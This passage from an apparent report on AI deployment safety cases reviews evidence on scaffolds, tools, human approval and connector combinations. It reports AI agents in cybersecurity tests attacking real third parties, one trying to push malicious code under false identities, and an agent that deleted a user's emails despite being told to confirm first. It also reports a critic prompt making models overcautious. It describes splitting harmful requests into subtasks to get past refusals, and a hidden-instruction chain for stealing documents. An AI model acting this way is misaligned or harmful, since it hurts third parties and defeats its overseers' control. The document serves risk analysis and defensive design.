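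A longer context window lets the model take in more text at once but gives the assistant no new source or power. It mainly affects the test premise, if the testers used short inputs. It can also break a coverage premise if a monitor can only process the first part of a long session. If employees can keep one session open for weeks, P4 remains true, since every session still starts without memory. But it protects the company much less than before, because a hostile document from the first day can influence answers on the twentieth.

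The effect of length alone is unclear. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps on ordinary tasks also tended to fall for more attacks, with a correlation of about 0.50 across models. Within a single model, they found almost no relation between run length and attack success. They measured steps, not the size of the context window, so their result cannot settle the question.

Removing a tool can also make a premise false if a safeguard relied on it. Nowaczyk describes an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of vehicles. Before it limits a vehicle's power, it tries the command in a simulator. In Nowaczyk's design, a failed check stops the agent and alerts a person, so if the operator removed the simulator, the fleet would lose some convenience but stay protected. If a programmer had instead written the software to skip an unavailable check, the agent would go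 on issuing commands without the simulator check, and the coverage premise would be false.

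## Evidence that behaviour changes when only the scaffold or tools change

Researchers can measure how much a new configuration weakens P1, the premise about the model's behaviour in tests, by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold or tools. A lower score may mean that the model behaves worse in the new configuration, that the scaffold mangled the test question, or that the marking software misread the answer. A company needs to know which explanation is right because it would have to fix its assistant in the first case and its test in the other two.

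### Safety benchmarks under three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same 2,617 questions, asked in four ways, and analysed 60,112 answers. The questions covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusals, including whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Gringras registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data.

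The baseline was a single direct call to the model. The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- A critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls each answer one without seeing the rest, and a final call combines their answers.

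This table gives the share of safe answers in direct calls and the change, in percentage points, under each scaffold:

| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
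| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Across all models, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points, which is within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as practically no change.

But large effects can cancel out in the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, while Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8. The critic also had a small average effect, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer. On bias questions where the passage leaves the answer open, accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%.

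The critic's instructions may explain the loss. In a follow-up with 300 bias questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how strongly the scaffold told the model to look for bias. The strongest wording lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. Answers shifted towards "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. This looks like a real change in behaviour, since the models became too cautious on questions they could otherwise answer.

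The null result for ReAct is limited evidence because the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs, and none of the tools had access to anything outside the conversation. A company whose agent searches and writes files all day therefore cannot rely on it for reassurance.

### Why the map-reduce scores fell

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the step that split them up usually dropped the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. Half of the original questions contained option markers, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did. The workers answered as though the questions were open-ended, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not been given.

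Gringras then gave the options back to the workers and reran 200 questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers in direct calls, 157 under ordinary map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, so the prompt's wording changed as well as its content. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause of the loss, because asking models to reason step by step without splitting the question changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

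Much of the 7.3-point fall comes from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. Employees rarely send an assistant such questions, so the figure is a poor forecast of what a company would see. The fault could still matter, because a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose a restriction or a warning.

The format of a question can affect the score more than the scaffold does. In a separate experiment with five models and 220 matched questions, removing the answer options raised the share of safe responses from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing them lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options to Opus 4.6 without them.

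These gaps reflect marking as well as behaviour, because software read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version while another model judged the open-ended answers. Marking can produce large errors by itself. A faulty search pattern once created a 48-point gap in Gringras's scores that disappeared on inspection. Detecting refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

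The study has other limits. Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. With Opus excluded, map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points. The scaffolds were plain versions of common designs, and each had its own internal prompts, so the results don't separate the effect of the structure from that of the wording. The study also did not test scheming or dangerous skills.

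### Harmful requests split into pieces

When a scaffold splits up a harmful request, a worker model may not see the part that would have made it refuse. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examines this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet often refused dangerous tasks when it worked alone, but almost never did when it was the operator in a larger system, where a coordinating model sent it one subtask at a time.

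To isolate the cause, the researchers reran tasks that the model had refused, using either the original instruction or the same task written out as a sequence of subtasks. Attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time with the original instruction, because the model does not refuse consistently from one run to the next, and 79.1% of the time with subtasks. Rerunning the original instruction made the comparison fairer, since a baseline of zero would have exaggerated the effect. Models in the study also tended to refuse when they first saw a task or not at all, so an agent that accepted a harmless-looking first step was unlikely to reconsider later. The subtask comparison covers only one model, in the role of operator.

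Changing the scaffold may affect other models differently. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* describes a test of five models under 11 conditions, in which harmful requests were spread over several files and read either by one agent or by separate sub-agents. DeepSeek V3.2 reached a mean score of 0.591 in one multi-agent condition, where a score near zero means that splitting the request gained almost nothing. Gemma 4 scored near zero in every multi-agent condition and was more vulnerable as a single agent. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted the harmful requests throughout.

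A deployer can't assume that sub-agents make an assistant either safer or less safe. If the platform operator starts dividing long tasks among several copies of the model, refusal tests that used whole requests no longer cover the parts each copy receives.

### Adding image tools, a page fetcher or web search

Splitting a task reduces the information the model sees, while most tools increase it. Several experiments suggest that adding information can also weaken refusals, even when no attacker has planted malicious content.

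Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests paired with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The models answered with and without four tools, which could zoom in, label objects, read text and run code on the picture. None of these tools looks up how to commit a crime, yet with them every model failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points. The share rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

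Two control experiments make this more convincing. One replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake, so the zoomed picture itself was not the cause.

In the other control experiment, five models received either short or elaborate instructions. Adding tools raised failures by about four points under both kinds of instructions, while instruction style made almost no difference.

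Takehi and colleagues suspect that models give the original request less weight once tool results are added. Models failed more often in runs with more tool calls, but this is weak support, because a model that is going to help with a request has more reason to call tools. Repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human markers on 97 of 100 samples. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers would be useful to a criminal.

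Web pages add new material, and the way they reach the model may also matter. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested eight fairly small open models on 320 harmful requests and 1,405 related web pages. They scored answers from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance, and delivered identical saved pages in three ways:

- The model fetched the page and answered the harmful request in the same turn. The average score was 2.66.
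- The researchers pasted the page into the prompt, with no tool. The average was 2.47.
- The model fetched the page in one turn and received the harmful request in the next. The average was 2.44.

Seven of the eight models did significantly worse when they fetched and answered in one turn than when the two steps were separated, but the difference was modest, at 0.22 on a five-point scale. The presence of a relevant page seems to matter more, since even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised scores by 25% on average compared with no page. The harmful details came from the model rather than the page, so filtering out dangerous pages would not prevent this problem.

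Part of that 25% may come from wording, since the requests that included a page also told the model to answer "based on the content". Nearly half of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs in the fetching condition contained only a tool call, so its score there is hard to interpret.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with search tools. The researchers gave five small or older models access to Wikipedia or the web through three agents and measured refusals on four benchmarks. The refusal rate fell in all 60 comparisons with the plain model. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of harmful requests without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to between 85% and 89%.

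The agents ran on ready-made frameworks, which can insert their own prompts. Nawal and colleagues wrote their own software to avoid this, so the smaller effects they found are easier to attribute to retrieval. Both studies suggest that giving the document assistant a page reader could weaken P1, even if the reader were restricted to trustworthy sites.

### Changes that improved safety or ability

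Scaffold changes can also make a model safer. The critic in Gringras's study raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points and of truthful answers by 4.1 points, though it worsened results on the bias questions. Yu and colleagues tested instructions to consider safety before searching and before answering. The results were mixed, but they concluded that such prompts fail to prevent the degradation. With Wikipedia access, the instructions raised LLaMA 3.2's refusal rate on one benchmark from 86% to 97%, close to the plain model's 98%. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 85% to 76%.

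*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could refuse to return results and explain why. Ordinary search tools return something for every query, which can lead a model to make up an answer from poor results. For two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, the change cut invented answers by 84% on questions that had no answer, without hurting accuracy on the others. It did little for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. For those models, the researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt. The tool also needs to recognise failed searches, and the realistic detectors they tried caught more failures only by refusing more good searches.

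A company that upgrades from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore lose most of the benefit of a safeguard in its search tool without changing the tool. Its safety case should record which model the safeguard was effective with.

Gains in ability matter because they use up the margin that a developer adds to its test results. Yu and colleagues found that Wikipedia access raised the quality of LLaMA 3.2's factual answers from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale. On a different set of questions, web access raised it from 3.30 to as much as 3.68. In Gringras's study, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by up to 5.5 points.

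These figures show that changing only the scaffold or tools can make a model more capable, but they can't be used to decide how large a developer's margin should be. LLaMA 3.2 is a small model and probably gains more from an encyclopaedia than a frontier model would. Answering factual questions is also very different from breaking into a computer network, where a scaffold that lets an agent retry for hours might add much more capability.

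### Internet access in cybersecurity tests

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how an assumption about internet access can be wrong, even at organisations whose business is testing AI. The incidents were not controlled experiments, and they provide little evidence of how often such conduct occurs in ordinary use.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting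 harm.

The agents reached third parties through internet access that AISI had deliberately given them for downloading tools, so they did not break out of containment. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. This reverses the usual case, because the models changed while their access stayed the same.

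Other features of the setup also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no monitor was watching the runs live. AISI did not vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the incident how much each contributed. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

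In follow-up experiments reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the challenge. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A test report based only on questions would have credited the model with good judgement and missed how it acted when given tools and a task. They found similar results in models from other companies.

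Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the second set of incidents, four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

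The false statement therefore misled the model as well as the testers. It may not fully explain the model's offensive actions, because Mythos 5 still took them when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The error was also hard to find afterwards. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

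Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new control that uses a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can work even when the configuration records are wrong, as long as the classifier recognises the connection.

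## More autonomy and the premise that a human will step in

That classifier still works if nobody reads its alert, but many other safeguards depend on a person responding. P5, for example, is the premise that a person reads each of the document assistant's answers before acting on it.

If the company lets the assistant send messages and edit records, P5 has to become the premise that a person will catch a harmful action. The company can make this premise false by letting the agent do more between checks, even without adding a tool or changing the model.

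### What "a human will catch it" assumes

The phrase combines five premises about any harmful action:

- The system tells a person about it.
- The person understands what it will do.
- The person has time to respond.
- The person can stop it or undo it.
- The person does so.

All five conditions have to hold for the same action. If each held 90% of the time when the ones before it on the list held, people would stop only about 59% of harmful actions (0.9⁵).

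Once someone gives a standing approval, the system stops notifying anyone of the actions it covers. An employee who clicks "always allow" while the agent is sending a routine reminder may not foresee the other messages it will send later. Sub-agents can also work out of sight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said that you can't really perceive what the sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are using.

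Longer runs make actions harder to understand, because a person who returns after 300 steps has to reconstruct what happened from a log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. The employees found the logs long and repetitive, and some had trouble resuming a task they had left. In one food order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

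A person running several agents in parallel has less time to supervise each one. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when necessary. While the engineer reads one agent's output, another can finish deleting a folder.

When an agent works in the background, the user may come back too late to stop it. Anthropic's *agent view*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that sessions keep running after the user closes the view. A user who comes back an hour later can restore a file the agent edited but can't recall an email it sent.

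Having a human present doesn't guarantee control of the agent either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. The instruction was only text given to the model, which is a weaker safeguard than a limit enforced by other software.

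Finally, a person who has the information, the time and a working stop button may still click "approve".

### Autonomy is separate from capability and permissions

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. Their scale is based on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the work is shared |
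|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

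An agent's autonomy is different from its permissions and its capability (what it can accomplish). An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has few permissions and a lot of autonomy. A very capable agent with many tools has little autonomy if it consults its user before every action.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which AI systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progress. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, which is more useful for a safety case because a company can quickly change an agent's autonomy in a settings menu. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to rate the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves.

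The settings menu can hide the difference between autonomy and permissions. When an administrator moves an action from "block" to "needs approval", the agent gains a power. Moving the action from "needs approval" to "always allow" adds no new power but removes the person from the decision. For example, if an employee approves each message the document assistant sends through its email connector, the assistant is at roughly Level 1. If the company then requires approval only for messages to customers, the assistant moves to about Level 4, with the same model and connector.

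The scale describes how a developer designed an agent, which may differ from how people use it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at Level 4. If the approver accepts everything, the agent operates close to Level 5, even if it is documented at a lower level.

### How people supervise agents now

The best data on supervision come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code but has a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do object to some decisions, though they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

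The settings files are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn, the stretch of work before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause.

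New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users switch from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That may be true, but the interruptions aren't evidence that anybody caught a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%).

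People also describe their own supervision as uneven. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 practitioners about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most (76.6%) said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, so respondents were probably less careful than they said.

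*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases of harm, they can't be used to estimate how often approval works, but they show that a system can ask for approval and still leave the user uninformed.

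Most of these figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. A small company could lose step-by-step approval because Anthropic changed a default. Users and administrators who have chosen a setting keep it, and administrators on enterprise plans get an email before the default changes.

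### What people miss when they do look

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Experiments with agents have found evidence of both.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

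The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had less to lose than a developer at work, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for careful employees. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, though testers who stayed long enough to see 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

More time and a better understanding of the task don't fully solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

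Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. This fits the premise about time, although some of the difference comes from the extra work that finding a defect creates.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. When a silent defect came right after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it can't reliably show how quickly alertness fades, but it is a reason to doubt that one bad incident will keep a company's staff vigilant.

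Better displays give human reviewers only limited help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. With the interface, they were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

### The arithmetic of losing P5

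Suppose the assistant with the email connector takes 40 actions a day and an employee reviews each one. Let one action in 1,000 be harmful, and let the employee catch 90% of the harmful ones. These numbers are invented. The expected number of harmful actions that slip through each day is

*N* × *h* × (1 − *r* × *c*),

where *N* is the number of actions, *h* the harmful share, *r* the share that the employee reviews and *c* the share of reviewed harmful actions that the employee catches. Here that gives 40 × 0.001 × (1 − 1 × 0.9) = 0.004, or about one in a working year of 250 days.

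The company then lets several copies of the assistant work in the background. They take 2,000 actions a day, and the employee reviews a random 5%. This leaves 2,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) = 1.91 harmful actions uncaught each day, about 480 times as many as before, although the model is no more likely to make a mistake.

The larger number of actions accounts for a factor of 50, and reviewing a smaller share of them accounts for a factor of about 9.6. If each review takes a minute, the employee used to spend 40 minutes a day reviewing and now spends 100, so the company may feel it is supervising the assistant more than ever. Reviewing all 2,000 actions would take over 33 hours a day.

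The result depends heavily on the 90% catch rate. If the employee caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 0.035 harmful actions a day would have slipped through before the change and 1.99 after it. Almost all of this 57-fold increase would come from the larger number of actions. A company that gives up weak review loses little protection per action, but its original safety case was much weaker than it thought.

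The company would have to stop 99.8% of harmful actions to return to 0.004 a day at the new volume. It could reasonably accept a higher total, since the assistant now does 50 times as much work, but someone would have to make that decision and write it into the safety case.

### What vendors offer in place of approval

Automated reviewers are the closest substitute for a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions before they run and blocks those that seem destructive or beyond what the user authorised. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. At that rate, 0.22 harmful actions a day would still run in the example. That is far fewer than 1.91, but 55 times the original 0.004.

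The rate varies with the kind of action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far in trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The sample is small, but the actions were real, so the result is more relevant to everyday work than a test with obviously dangerous commands.

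A deployer that relies on such a reviewer needs to know how well it catches the kinds of harmful action the deployer's own agent might take. Code reviewers look for deleted branches and leaked passwords, but the document assistant might send the pricing plan to the wrong Sam. The deployer also needs to know what happens after a block. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, but if there is no interface for asking a person, it ends the process instead. If the employee is away, falling back to manual approval can protect the company only by making the agent wait.

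Sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, so fewer actions need review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three.

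OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and its network and file limits stay the same when a user switches to auto-review mode. Only the reviewer changes, so the agent gets more autonomy but no new permissions.

A safety case for this arrangement needs evidence that the sandbox holds and that nothing inside it could cause unacceptable harm, because the sandbox is the only check on 93% of the actions. It also needs evidence about the reviewer, which caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager agent behavior in OpenAI's tests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and is not meant to protect against scheming.

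A spending limit can cap a loss even if nobody notices the purchase, but it doesn't limit the harm from a leaked document. The company has to show that the limit covers all agents and tools together, since ten agents with a limit of $500 each can spend $5,000. The payment system should enforce the limit, because an instruction in the prompt may fail, as it did with the researcher's inbox.

Rules such as "never spend" or "never delete" depend on software recognising which tools spend or delete. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on this classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The test used only honest descriptions, and Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

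Being able to undo an action gives the person more time to step in, but only if somebody notices the mistake before the old version expires and before others act on the wrong record. The company should test that it can restore every kind of record the agent edits, from backups that the agent has no permission to change. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents. At 2,000 actions a day, that share would be 16 irreversible actions. It makes sense for the reviewer to spend most of their time on these.

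### Whether selective review is better

Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. The experiments support one part of the case for selective review, that approving every step was often weak oversight. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, also accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

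Selecting which actions to review can help a great deal if the selection finds the harmful ones. In the example, if the 5% that the employee reviews contain 80% of the harmful actions, 0.56 harmful actions a day go uncaught instead of 1.91. The company would need evidence for the 80%, and the employee would need to keep catching 90% of the harmful actions they review.

Yan's experiment casts doubt on whether people become more careful when they get fewer requests. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

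One group approved or refused each action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Most of them chose "ask" for most rules, so they still saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 in the first group. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. When the assistant asked them about one of the seven, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

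In a third group, a model screened the actions and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. The weak point was therefore the participants' decisions rather than the screening.

The experiment has limits. Going beyond a request is not always harmful, and 88% of the first group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nothing real was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the effect of a month of constant requests. Still, a company can't assume that fewer prompts will lead to better decisions.

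*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that long use of automation gradually erodes the skills overseers need. Selective review may make this worse, because the person sees only the difficult cases and gets little practice with ordinary ones. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some indirect support for the argument. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programming skill seems to matter more than experience with the tool, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

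The best choice depends on how the company handled approvals before. Anthropic's engineers describe auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action. They recommend that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

People can also step in before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents while they configure them and plan the work. By contrast, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant pattern in agents at the time. Checking at the end works for a draft report, but it can't stop a message that the agent has already sent.

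The company with the document assistant could replace P5 with three narrower premises. The first is that a named employee approves every message that leaves the company. The second is that the company can restore every edited record for 30 days, and somebody checks a sample of the edits each week. The third is that the employee who approves messages catches at least 90% of harmful ones. The company can test the third premise the way Anthropic did, by occasionally slipping in harmful-looking requests that the software will never carry out and counting how many the employee refuses.

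## Why safe components can form an unsafe system

A company can add only connectors that pass review and still end up with an unsafe assistant. This happens when the harm requires two or more connectors together and the company reviewed each one separately.

A safety property is compositional if joining two systems that have it always gives a system that has it too. Safety can fail this test. Suppose two capabilities, *u₁* and *u₂*, together enable a forbidden outcome *f*, but neither does so alone. If *f* is theft from a bank account, *u₁* could be having the card and *u₂* knowing the PIN. A system with only *u₁* and a system with only *u₂* are both safe, but joining them gives an unsafe system. Telephone companies ran into the same problem when call features that worked on their own malfunctioned together.

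### Working out what a set of capabilities leads to

A mathematical framework from March 2026 extends this example to systems with many capabilities. Each capability is a point, or vertex, and each rule adds further capabilities to a system only when it already has all the capabilities the rule requires.

The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that *A* leads to, including *A* itself. A computer can find it step by step:

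1. Start with the capabilities in *A*, and note how many conditions each rule is still missing.
2. Take each capability in turn and lower the count of every rule that needs it.
3. When a rule's count reaches zero, add its results to the set and process them in the same way.
4. Stop when there is nothing left to process.

A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. The framework's main theorem is that safe sets are not closed under union, so two sets can each be safe while their union is not. The example above proves the theorem, because cl({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*} and cl({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}, but cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}.

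The theorem still allows for cases where checking components separately works. If every rule had a single condition, anything the combined system could reach would already be within reach of one of its parts, so two safe parts would always make a safe whole. Unsafe combinations of safe parts come from rules whose conditions are spread over several components. Engineers can also make a component's guarantee depend on stated assumptions about its surroundings, which is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

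Every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, because removing capabilities can't trigger additional rules. A company can switch ten connectors on or off in 1,024 combinations, but if one calculation shows that all ten are safe together, it doesn't need to check the other 1,023.

The framework's author calls the mathematics known and discloses a related provisional patent, so there may be a commercial interest in its adoption.

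### Three approvals for the document assistant

Suppose the company approved the assistant's document search first. Later the purchasing department asks for a connector that reads suppliers' emails, and the support department asks for one that posts answers on the company's public help forum. The three connectors supply one capability each:

- *r*: the assistant can read confidential documents.
- *t*: the assistant takes in text written by outsiders.
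- *o*: the assistant can send text outside the company.

The forbidden outcome *f* is that an outsider steals a confidential document. Three rules lead to it:

- Rule 1: *t* gives *h*, an outsider's ability to steer the assistant through hidden instructions.
- Rule 2: *r* and *h* together give *c*, the outsider's ability to make the assistant load a document of the outsider's choice.
- Rule 3: *c* and *o* together give *f*.

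With all three connectors, the calculation starts from {*r*, *t*, *o*}. Rule 1 fires at once and adds *h*. Rule 2 now has both its conditions and adds *c*, after which rule 3 adds *f*. No pair of connectors gets that far:

| Starting capabilities | Added by the rules | Theft possible? |
|---|---|---|
| *r*, *t* | *h*, *c* | No |
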